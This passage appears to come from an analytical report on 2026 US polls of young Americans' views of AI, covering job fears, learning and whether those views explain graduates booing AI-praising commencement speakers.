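Among people who took a side, YouGov's and Annenberg's results are almost identical for older people but differ by more than 20 points for the young. Among all under-30s, including those who were neutral or unsure, 30% gave a positive answer in YouGov's poll, compared with 9% and 11% in Annenberg's two waves. The margin of error on those differences is about nine points, so small samples can't explain them.

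The fieldwork dates cannot explain the difference between the polls either. Annenberg ran one wave before YouGov's April and May polls and one after, and young adults were the most negative group in both. For timing to explain the difference, they would have had to become less negative in the spring and more negative again by the summer.

The type of panel is therefore a likely cause. YouGov's young volunteers may be unusually at ease with technology, and even a few who click favourable answers without reading the questions could have a large effect. In YouGov's April survey, 13% of under-30s expected AI's effects on society to be "very positive", compared with 4% of people aged 65 and over. If 10% of the under-30s surveyed had picked "very positive" carelessly, removing them would raise the negative share among those who took a side from 59% to 69%, more than halfway to Pew's figure.

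This is only an illustration. YouGov removed inattentive respondents from its May poll, and the enthusiasm of those who remain in its surveys may well be sincere. The questions also differ in ways that could affect young and old people differently. For example, YouGov's middle answer was "neither positive nor negative", while Annenberg's was "equal". A pollster could separate the effect of the panel from the effect of the wording by asking a random panel and an opt-in panel the same question in the same week.

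Young adults are more pessimistic than older ones about whether AI will do harm, according to polls of random panels, which are the better guide on this question. The evidence that young adults are more worried about AI in general is weaker, because Pew, which also used a random panel, found in June that the youngest and oldest adults were about equally concerned.

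## What do young Americans fear AI will do to their jobs and learning?

Most young Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, and most see it as at least a minor threat to their own prospects. An even larger majority think it will probably make learning harder. But one of the most widely cited job figures from May 2026 came from a question that didn't mention AI. The evidence on how much AI has already hurt young people's employment is also mixed.

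### A question that left out AI

In the Gallup World Poll, 43% of Americans aged 15 to 34 thought it was a good time to find a local job, Riccardi (2026) reported for the AP. The share was 75% in 2022, according to CBS News.

Most of that fall happened in 2024 and 2025. According to Gallup's *Young Americans' Job Market Pessimism Stands Out Globally* (2026), the share dropped 15 points to 55% in 2024 and another 12 points in 2025, which implies it was still about 70% in 2023. Over the same two years, it fell 15 points among people aged 35 to 54 and six points among those 55 and over.

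Gallup suggested that AI might be part of the reason but added that "the data do not measure this directly". CBS News quoted the suggestion without that caveat.

Some of the evidence fits Gallup's idea. The fall came after chatbots had become popular, and the gloomiest group was young graduates who hadn't yet found full-time work. Graduates were also gloomier in a separate Gallup survey of workers, in which 19% of those with a degree thought it was a good time to find a quality job, compared with 35% of those without one (Fortune, 2026). Fortune attributed this gap to two years of weak hiring in white-collar fields such as software, customer service and advertising. AI may have contributed to that weakness, but workers can notice weak hiring without knowing its cause.

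Other results in the World Poll count against AI as the main cause. Young people in other advanced economies also have chatbots, yet their optimism about local jobs has held up, with an average of 51% saying it was a good time to look. This isn't decisive, because American employers may have adopted AI faster. But Gallup also notes that young Americans were more negative about the job market in the early 2010s than they are now, so a weak economy can evidently make them this pessimistic without AI.

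### How many see AI as a threat to their prospects?

In November 2025, the Harvard Youth Poll asked young Americans how much of a threat AI was to their job prospects. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025) reports that 26% saw a major threat, 33% a minor threat and 23% no threat, while 16% didn't know. In total, 59% saw AI as a threat, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration.

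The AP's "about 70%" of college students presumably adds major and minor threats together in the same way. Harvard Institute of Politics doesn't give that figure in its own summary of the AI findings, but it is plausible. Students at four-year colleges made up 21% of the sample, and if 70% of them saw a threat, the share among everyone else would be

$$\frac{59 - 0.21 \times 70}{0.79} \approx 56\%$$

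which is only modestly lower. With 324 of these students in the sample, the margin of error on their 70% would be about seven points.

College students gave a less alarming answer when the same Harvard poll asked whether advances in AI would create more opportunities for them or take more away. 45% expected to lose opportunities and 16% expected to gain them, while the rest expected no change, didn't know or didn't answer. Students can see AI as a threat because it could harm them, yet still expect things to turn out all right. "About 70% see AI as a threat" accurately reports the first question, but it doesn't mean that 70% expect AI to leave them worse off.

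Harvard has published two editions since then, and neither repeats the question about job prospects. The spring edition, whose interviews ended five weeks before the first booing, had no question about AI. It asked 342 students at four-year colleges how easily their classmates would find a permanent job after graduating, and Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) reports that 70% thought it would be difficult. The AP's figure is the same by coincidence, as Harvard's question was about the state of the economy.

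Harvard's fall poll surveyed 2,024 people aged 18 to 29 between September 30 and October 7. In it, 64% said that AI replacing jobs was a serious threat to their long-term financial security, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). The earlier 59% figure came from a question about any threat to job prospects, not a serious threat to financial security, so the two figures don't establish a rise in concern.

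AI was also not the biggest worry on that list. In *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump*, Peck and Talev (2026) report that 79% named rising prices and the cost of living, 68% named the power of large corporations, and 68% named trade wars.

### The country's jobs and one's own

Two YouGov polls from the same week in May seem to contradict each other about age. In the poll for CBS News, conducted from May 13 to 15, under-30s were the least likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the US, at 57%, compared with 65% of people aged 30 to 44, 70% of those aged 45 to 64 and 66% of those aged 65 and over. The 13-point gap between the youngest group and the 45-to-64 group has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so it's probably real among the kind of people YouGov reaches.

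In the Economist/YouGov poll a few days earlier, under-30s were more worried than older adults. YouGov asked how worried people were that AI would replace jobs that they and their families depended on, and 60% of under-30s were somewhat or very worried, compared with 51% of all adults. If under-30s make up a fifth of adults, the share among people aged 30 and over was about 49%.

Both results can be right because the questions cover different people's jobs. Many older people are retired and have no job to lose, but they can still predict what will happen to other people's jobs. YouGov itself notes that some people may not depend on jobs very much.

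In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults how worried they were about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. According to the center's *AI Topline* (2026), 28% were very or somewhat worried, and another 30% said they weren't working. Excluding those who weren't working raises the worried share to about 40% (28 out of 70).

The two YouGov questions also differed in that CBS asked for a prediction, while *The Economist* asked about worry. A 22-year-old who thinks AI will probably create as many jobs as it destroys may still worry a lot because they have no work experience to fall back on. A student who lives on a parent's salary may also worry about the parent's job.

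People are usually more pessimistic about the country than about their own lives, and the two views can be consistent. If AI eliminated one job in twenty, people who predicted fewer jobs would be right, but 19 in 20 workers would keep theirs. In a February poll described in YouGov (2026), most Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs. YouGov later put the share at about two-thirds, well above the 51% who worried about their own family's jobs in May. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar gap among registered voters in April. Those who thought AI hurt US job creation outnumbered those who thought it helped by 35 points, but by only five points when asked about people's daily lives. Among under-30s, unusually, personal worry (60%) was about as common as national pessimism (57%).

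The Axios Harris Poll asked about something in between, the job opportunities and wages of "people like them". In that poll, 42% of Gen Z expected AI to do harm, compared with 33% of millennials, 39% of Generation X and 37% of baby boomers (Axios, 2026). Millennials stood out, while Gen Z was close to the two oldest generations. Axios attributes millennials' confidence partly to being established in their jobs and partly to being better with technology than their elders. Being established can't be the whole explanation, since Generation X is at least as established and worries more.

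### Do young adults expect fewer job losses than older people?

Polls that recruit people at random don't support the age gap that CBS found. The table compares four national polls from 2026.

| Poll | Recruitment | Young adults who expect fewer jobs | All adults who expect fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, May | Opt-in panel | 57% | 65% |
| Bentley-Gallup survey | Probability panel | 75% | 79% |
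| Pew Research Center, June | Probability panel | 73% | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Random phone numbers | 81% | About 70% |

"Young adults" means people under 30 in every row except Quinnipiac's, which covers adult members of Gen Z. Gallup asked about the next 10 years and Pew about the next 20, while CBS set no time limit.

In Pew's June survey, McClain and Park found that under-30s (73%) were about as likely to expect fewer jobs as people aged 30 to 49 (74%) and 50 to 64 (72%). Only people aged 65 and over were less likely to expect this, at 63%. Quinnipiac University described Gen Z as the most pessimistic generation.

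The polls differ most on how many young people think AI will add jobs. In the CBS poll, 21% of under-30s thought so, compared with 5% in the Bentley-Gallup survey. YouGov's young volunteers also gave unusually positive answers about AI's effects on society, so the type of panel is again a likely cause.

CBS News (2026) suggests another explanation: younger people may foresee fewer job cuts because they know AI better. Other answers in its poll only partly support this. Under-30s were less likely than people aged 45 to 64 to think that AI companies wanted to replace human workers (72% compared with 81%). But they were also less likely than people aged 65 and over to think that the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances (65% compared with 79%), and familiarity with AI should have made them more likely to think so.

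Young adults used to be less worried than middle-aged people about what AI would do to the country's jobs. In 2024, 61% of under-30s told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs, compared with 69% of people aged 50 to 64. The share among under-30s has since risen by 12 points. Gallup found a similar rise, from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. Both polls used random panels, and both show that many young adults have recently come to expect job losses, so the CBS result is better treated as an exception than as evidence that young people are unconcerned.

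### What has happened to young people's jobs?

The job market that graduates entered in 2026 was weak. Unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 was 7.6% in April, compared with 4.3% for all workers, according to Labor Department figures that CBS News cites. Young people nearly always have higher unemployment, partly because so many are looking for a first job, so that gap alone is weak evidence about AI's effect. Changes over time are more informative, and Hollingsworth and Gecker report that unemployment among college graduates aged 22 to 27 had reached its highest level in a dozen years. But it was therefore at least as high around 2014, long before employers could use chatbots.

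To detect an effect of AI, researchers need to compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work with those in which it can't. A study led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, published in August 2025, made this comparison. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A record number of 18-year-olds are set to graduate into an economy*, reports that the study found that since late 2022, employers had hired fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to automation. Research by the bank Goldman Sachs is consistent with this. CBS News reports that job openings in highly exposed occupations, such as legal assistant, proofreader and insurance claims clerk, had fallen below their pre-pandemic level.

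These findings match young people's fears better than the overall unemployment rate does. When an employer stops advertising jobs but keeps its staff, experienced workers may hardly notice, while newcomers find it harder to get hired. A small effect on total employment could still be a serious problem for people leaving college.

Many of the occupations exposed to AI are also office jobs that people can do from home, though. Axios mentions reports that remote work and employers' reluctance to train inexperienced staff might explain the drop in hiring of young white-collar workers. If new recruits are harder to train remotely, hiring would fall in many of the same occupations even without AI. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which made expansion more expensive, particularly for technology companies.

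Other research has found little harm so far, or even a gain. Economists described AI's effect on the labour market as "relatively muted", according to CBS News. Axios cites research by the consulting firm EY-Parthenon that AI was creating more jobs than it eliminated, and that fewer chief executives expected it to reduce hiring than a year earlier. CBS News also reports that "AI engineer" was the fastest-growing job title among young workers on LinkedIn, which added 75,000 US postings for the job between 2023 and 2025. There could be a net gain in jobs despite the losses that Brynjolfsson's team found, since the new jobs may go to people with different skills, and a graduate who hoped to become a proofreader can't easily become an AI engineer.

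There is reasonable evidence that young people have found it harder to get into some occupations exposed to AI, but much weaker evidence that AI has reduced employment overall. Neither finding shows that the fears are mistaken, because Pew and Gallup asked about the next 10 or 20 years, and a study of hiring up to mid-2025 can't measure the effect of AI systems released since.

Young people do seem to overestimate how many jobs AI has already taken. The polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 for Axios between July 29 and August 4, 2026. Talev (2026), in *Youth poll*, reports that 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Only 3% said it had happened to them, and the other 24% knew someone. Those numbers are compatible, because many people can know the same unlucky worker. If 3% of young adults had lost a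 job this way and each respondent knew ten others well enough to have heard about it, the share who knew at least one would be

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

assuming that the losses were spread evenly. Job losses that affect few people can therefore feel common. Some of the 3% may also be wrong about the cause. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, told Talev that with AI "it's easy to point to one faceless thing".

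In the same survey, 78% said finding a job would be difficult if they were looking. But 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier.

### Young workers' doubts about AI at work

Gen Z workers are also wary. In the 2026 Gallup Gen Z survey, 48% of them said the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, 15% said the reverse, and the rest thought them about equal. A year earlier, 37% had said the risks were greater and 20% the benefits.

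In 2026, Gallup reported that Gen Z workers were "more than three times as likely" to say AI's risks outweigh its benefits as to say the reverse (48% to 15%). Lichtenberg instead wrote that they were three times as likely as older workers to think the risks outweigh the benefits. The survey can't support that comparison, because it included nobody over 29.

The question didn't define the risks, so workers may have been thinking of mistakes as well as job losses. When asked which work they would trust more, 69% chose work that a person did without AI, 28% chose work done with its help, and almost nobody chose work done by AI alone. A worker who has had to correct a chatbot's errors could see a lot of risk in AI without expecting it to take anyone's job.

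### Will AI make learning harder?

The worry about learning is more widespread than any of the fears about personal job prospects. In a Gallup poll, 80% of Gen Z respondents thought it was likely that "AI designed to mainly complete tasks faster" would make learning more difficult in the future (34% "very likely" and 46% "somewhat likely").

The wording probably raised the total. Respondents could choose from four answers, two on each side, with no neutral option. The question was also specifically about AI designed to complete tasks quickly, the kind most likely to do a student's work. When Gallup offered a neutral answer on a related question about AI's effect on careful thinking about information, only 42% said AI would hurt. The 34% who thought harm to learning was very likely may better indicate how many people feel strongly about it.

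The 74 reports that 83% of Gen Z adults thought AI was likely to make learning harder, compared with 74% of school pupils. The nine-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about six points. Adults may be quicker to see what they would have missed if a chatbot had done their homework. They also use AI less often than pupils, and less frequent users tend to view it more negatively.

Many young people expect AI to both help and harm learning. Although belief in its benefits had fallen, 46% still agreed that AI can speed up learning. Since 80% thought it likely to make learning harder, at least a quarter of Gen Z must have held both views. The two views are compatible, because students who use AI to understand a topic quickly may also skip the practice they need to remember it. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' 2025 poll, 63% of college students trusted AI at least a fair amount to teach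 or tutor them, and the same share trusted it to help with assignments.

In the Gallup survey, 52% of school pupils expected to need AI skills for education after high school, and 48% for their future careers. Since 74% thought AI was likely to make learning harder, at least 26% held that view and also expected to need AI skills for further study. Axios wrote in May that AI was forcing college students to "rethink their majors", but gave no figure for how many had done so.

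## Do the polls explain why graduates booed?

The polls help explain why booing broke out on several campuses, but not why one crowd booed and another stayed quiet. No pollster surveyed the people at these ceremonies. The best evidence that the crowds were booing AI is the timing of the boos.

### From a poll to a boo

Axios' remark that Caulfield could have avoided the jeers by checking the polls works fairly well as advice. A speaker facing thousands of young people should know that many of them dislike AI, and it takes only some of them to make a noise. As an explanation of the booing it needs more, because all of the following would have to be true:

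- The graduates felt about AI roughly as the people in the national samples did.
- Low hope or high anger led them to boo.
- They were booing AI, and not the speaker or something about the occasion.

The evidence that the national samples describe these graduates is only indirect. None of the three main figures comes from a sample of graduating students, and Gallup finished its interviews on March 4, two months before Caulfield spoke. The gap in time probably matters little, since Pew found young adults' concern at a new high in June. The difference between graduates and the people polled could matter more. A Lumina Foundation-Gallup study found that 57% of US college students used AI in their coursework weekly and 20% daily, according to *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). Frequent users tend to be less angry about AI, so graduates may be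 less angry than Gen Z as a whole.

No poll shows that these feelings lead people to boo, because no pollster asked. The 82% figure Axios cited is also unhelpful here, because it covers everyone who didn't say they were hopeful, including people with no feelings about AI, who have no obvious reason to boo. The 31% of Gen Z who said AI makes them angry are more likely to have booed.

Even that share of graduates could boo loudly enough to be heard across a stadium. The University of Arizona planned to confer about 10,000 degrees at Schmidt's ceremony, which more than 30,000 guests attend in a usual year. If every graduate came and 31% were angry about AI, about 3,100 angry graduates were there. If all of them had booed, they would have made up less than 8% of a crowd of 40,000. At the 2025 anger level of 22%, there would have been about 2,200 angry graduates. The rise in anger made booing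 more likely, but there were probably enough angry graduates to boo loudly a year earlier, so the rise alone can't explain why the booing happened in 2026.

### The graduates' own reasons

Olivia Malone, a 22-year-old headed to law school, attended the Arizona ceremony. She told the AP that students there are discouraged from using AI and penalized when they do, and then had to listen to "the champion of AI", according to The Denver Gazette's *Graduates are booing pep talks on AI at college commencements*. She said the speech felt like an advertisement for Gemini, Google's chatbot.

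Malone complained about inconsistency, which doesn't require pessimism about AI. A student who liked chatbots but had lost marks for using one might have been just as annoyed.

Sami Wargo, who studied digital media at Marquette, had noticed a similar contradiction. Most of her classes banned AI, but many of the employers she applied to wanted people who could "collaborate with AI". She had sent about 30 applications without an offer. Students had petitioned Marquette to replace Duffey, the AI promoter from Adobe. Wargo said she had booed, and she called the choice "a little bit tone deaf" given the threat to her class's jobs. Her reason is close to what the job polls measure.

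Two others gave NPR reasons that went beyond jobs. Maggie Simmons, who was due to graduate from the University of Denver in June, said her gut reaction was that she would have been in the crowd booing. Michigan Public reported that she was worried about jobs, the planet, and harm to Black and minority communities. Kareen Gill, a recent graduate of American University, said that AI was "making billionaires richer and depleting our environment". NPR didn't report that either of them had attended a ceremony where people booed.

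Of these four graduates, only Wargo is known to have booed. Reporters trying to explain the booing also had little reason to quote people who heard a speech and didn't mind it.

Some people who work with the young think the resentment has as much to do with how others talk about AI as with AI itself. Many of psychologist Julie Lee's young patients feel that others are pushing AI on them. She told CBS News that they don't expect parents or teachers to change how things are, but want empathy. Janfaza (2026), drawing on listening sessions with young people, writes in *A chorus of Gen Z graduation boos* that they are tired of being told how to feel about AI, and that many use it only because they feel they have to. One student in Arkansas did a timed job assignment without AI, then realised that other applicants had probably used it.

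Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who studies how students use AI, told Rogelberg that students hear a "corporate mouthpiece narrative" when technology executives cheer for AI at a commencement. She said students fear they won't find a job and feel a disconnect.

None of the three had surveyed the crowds, and Lee's patients may be more anxious than most people their age. But the three accounts agree, and they would explain how students who use AI every week could boo a speech in favour of it. Borchetta's "Deal with it" is almost exactly the attitude Lee's patients describe, although the graduates had started booing before he said it.

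### Were they booing AI or the speaker?

The graduates at Central Florida were almost certainly booing AI. After the first boos, Caulfield said that only a few years earlier AI had not been a factor in people's lives, and the graduates cheered. She then said it was now in the palm of our hand, and they jeered again. The speaker, audience and occasion were the same for both sentences, so dislike of Caulfield can't explain why the reaction changed. Some graduates may have been joining in for fun by then, but they were still reacting to what she said about AI.

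A week earlier, graduates of Grand Valley State University in Michigan had cheered Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak for talking about AI. He told them they all had AI, meaning "actual intelligence", according to WGVU News' *The Woz at GVSU* (2026). Miami Herald's *Graduates cheered Steve Wozniak's affirmation of humans over AI* (2026), a commentary by someone who sat on the stage, describes "full-throated cheering". The writer was making a case to business and political leaders, which may have influenced that description, but Nautilus' *Finally a Commencement Speech That Gets AI Right* (2026) also reports applause and cheers. These graduates evidently didn't mind a speaker mentioning AI when he ranked them above it.

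Schmidt's case is much less clear, because students had objected to him before he spoke. Michelle Ritter, his former girlfriend and business partner, filed a lawsuit in November 2025 alleging sexual assault and harassment. Schmidt denies the allegations, and his attorney called them "false and defamatory", as the Arizona Daily Star (2026) reported. A judge sent the dispute to arbitration in March.

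Students also pointed out that Schmidt's name appears in the Epstein files, the records from investigations of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Being named in the files doesn't imply wrongdoing. The Daily Wildcat, the university's student newspaper, reported that it was unclear what connection the two men had, and a spokesman for Schmidt told the AP that Schmidt had "nothing to do with" Epstein.

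A petition to cancel the speech had more than 1,260 signatures two days before the ceremony, up from 850 a week earlier. Student groups planned to hand out flyers about the lawsuit and asked people to boo or turn their backs when Schmidt came on, according to a second article in the Arizona Daily Star (2026).

Some people seem to have done as the groups asked. PC Gamer's *'I understand that fear'* (2026), the most detailed account of the order of events, says the booing began before Schmidt reached the lectern. The crowd rumbled during his opening remarks about technology, then erupted when he mentioned that *Time* magazine had chosen "the architects of artificial intelligence" as its person of the year. Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech* says the atmosphere changed when he turned to AI. It doesn't mention earlier booing, but the two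 accounts are compatible if the first boos were scattered and the later ones widespread. Malone heard people around her yelling "Epstein files!"

So AI didn't set off the first boos, but it probably made the booing much louder. The later boos are also hard to interpret, because people protesting against Schmidt may have waited for lines that others would boo too. The motives also overlapped. Audrey Zelinka, a graduating master's student who belonged to one of the protesting groups, told the Star that they already disagreed with Google's AI policies and military work before they looked into the allegations.

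Leaving AI out of a speech didn't guarantee a calm reception either. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, avoided the subject at Stanford University on June 14, and hundreds of students walked out, according to *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai dodges AI at Stanford graduation speech* (Moore, 2026). Polls about AI would not have predicted this walkout. The campus chapter of Students for Justice in Palestine organised it and accused Google of collaborating with the Israeli government, Fortune (2026) reported.

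### Why did Huang's audience stay quiet?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, said at Carnegie Mellon University two days after Caulfield's speech that AI would change every industry and be a net positive. Axios reported "no audible pushback". A national poll gives one figure for the whole country, so it can't explain why this audience reacted differently from Caulfield's. The difference must come from who was listening, what the speaker said or how he said it.

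| Speaker, May 2026 | Audience | Message about AI | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Wozniak, May 1 | Grand Valley State graduates | Graduates have "actual intelligence" | Cheers |
| Gloria Caulfield, May 8 | Central Florida graduates in arts, humanities and communication | AI is the next industrial revolution | Boos, with cheers for a line about life before AI |
| Scott Borchetta, May 9 | Middle Tennessee State graduates | AI is rewriting music production, so make it work for you | Boos |
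| Jensen Huang, May 10 | Graduates from all of Carnegie Mellon | AI will change every industry, and fear is not the answer | No audible protest |
| Eric Schmidt, May 15 | Graduates from all of the University of Arizona | AI will touch everything, and graduates can help shape it | Boos before and during the speech |
| Chris Duffey, date not reported | Marquette undergraduates | Innovation shows what can be done, but people decide what should be | Boos from at least part of the audience |

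Huang's remarks were about as sweeping as Caulfield's. He also told graduates that AI was unlikely to replace them but "someone using AI better than you might", which is not very reassuring in a poor job market.

Huang took a warmer tone, telling the graduates that no generation had ever had more powerful tools or greater opportunities and that everyone stood "at the same starting line", according to Carnegie Mellon University (2026). He also urged engineers and policymakers to advance AI's abilities and its safety together, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang tells Carnegie Mellon's class of 2026* (2026) reported.

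But other speakers were booed even when they took a considerate tone. Schmidt called the graduates' fears rational and told them they could influence how AI develops, but the booing continued. PC Gamer's writer thought he had undermined his show of sympathy by blaming social media for amplifying those fears. Duffey's line about people deciding what should be done was gentler than anything Huang is known to have said, but Wargo and the students around her still booed him.

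The audience is a more promising explanation. Caulfield was speaking only to graduates in fields such as writing and the arts, where AI can already imitate much of the work. Huang was speaking at Carnegie Mellon, a leading centre of AI research, where he had spent the morning looking at students' work in computer science and robotics. Many graduates there could reasonably expect AI to bring them jobs. But the university awarded more than 5,800 degrees that day in all its subjects, including the arts, so some of Huang's listeners must have had the same worries as Caulfield's.

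Their silence doesn't prove that they agreed with him. CBS News found every emotion in the Gallup survey among students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, another centre of AI research. One was hopeful about drug discovery and cancer research. Another, days from graduating, feared that younger people would grow up never having to think for themselves, and a third saw AI companies as a threat to Americans' well-being. An audience with such mixed views could easily sit quietly through a speech, especially if it respected the speaker.

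Six speeches are too few to tell these explanations apart, because the speakers differed in fame and expertise as well as in everything the table shows.

### How much can a noisy crowd show?

The main reason to think the polls explain the booing is that several crowds reacted alike. Graduates in Florida, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Arizona booed a property executive, a music executive, a software company's AI promoter and a former head of Google. These speakers had little in common except that they praised AI or told graduates to get used to it. Anger about AI among Gen Z had risen by nine points in the year before. A widespread dislike of AI can explain why graduates booed both Schmidt and Caulfield, which objections to Schmidt alone can't do. Borchetta's audience booed only a day after Caulfield's, probably too soon for many of them to be copying her audience.

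The booing at Glendale Community College is weaker evidence for this case than it seems. Graduates there had just crossed the stage without hearing their names, so they would have had reason to boo whatever kind of system had failed.

One reason to doubt that the polls explain the booing is that a crowd is not a representative sample, and a minority can make most of the noise. In 2023, protesters at Boston University chanted at David Zaslav, the head of Warner Bros. Discovery, to pay his writers, who were on strike. According to the university president's account, *A Lesson from BU's 150th Commencement*, the protesters were a minority of the 23,000 people present, and others applauded Zaslav. The president had an interest in making the protest look small, but it still dominated the occasion. Booing is easy to hear on a video, but viewers can't tell whether the people who stay quiet are content,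 bored or annoyed. Some of the booing may also have come from relatives.

The known incidents may also be unrepresentative, because videos of booing spread more widely than speeches about AI that get polite applause. Once booing AI became news, reporters looked for more cases, which is how the Tennessee video became widely known. Nobody seems to have counted the commencement speakers who praised AI in 2026 without being booed. If there were hundreds, booing was a rare reaction, and widespread anger would be a poor explanation for it. Later audiences may also have booed partly because they had seen others do it.

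On balance, the polls suggest that praising AI to graduates was risky in May 2026. But they are weak evidence of what any particular crowd was thinking, and they suggest the same risk for Huang as for Caulfield. Axios wrote of a "hate wave" and two days later took a milder view, concluding that young people "aren't vehemently anti-AI" but are afraid of being left behind.

A survey of attendees would give a much better answer. A university has its graduates' email addresses, so it could draw a random sample and ask whether they booed and why, before showing them any list of reasons. It could then repeat Gallup's questions about hope and anger, and ask what they had thought of the speaker beforehand. If angry graduates booed far more often than others who had the same opinion of the speaker, the explanation drawn from the polls would look strong.

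A survey asking graduates why they booed would need a large sample. If one graduate in ten had booed, 1,000 interviews would include about 100 of them, and the margin of error on their answers would be about ten points. Pollsters would also have to conduct the survey soon after the ceremony, because graduates who have read that the booing was about AI may start to remember it that way.

Recordings of commencements could provide evidence that a survey can't. Many universities post them online, so researchers could search those from 2025 and 2026 for every speech that mentioned AI, including speeches that never made the news, and measure the crowd's noise after each mention. That would show how often graduates booed, whether praise for AI drew more boos than the same speaker's other remarks, and whether booing increased between the two years as anger did in Gallup's survey.
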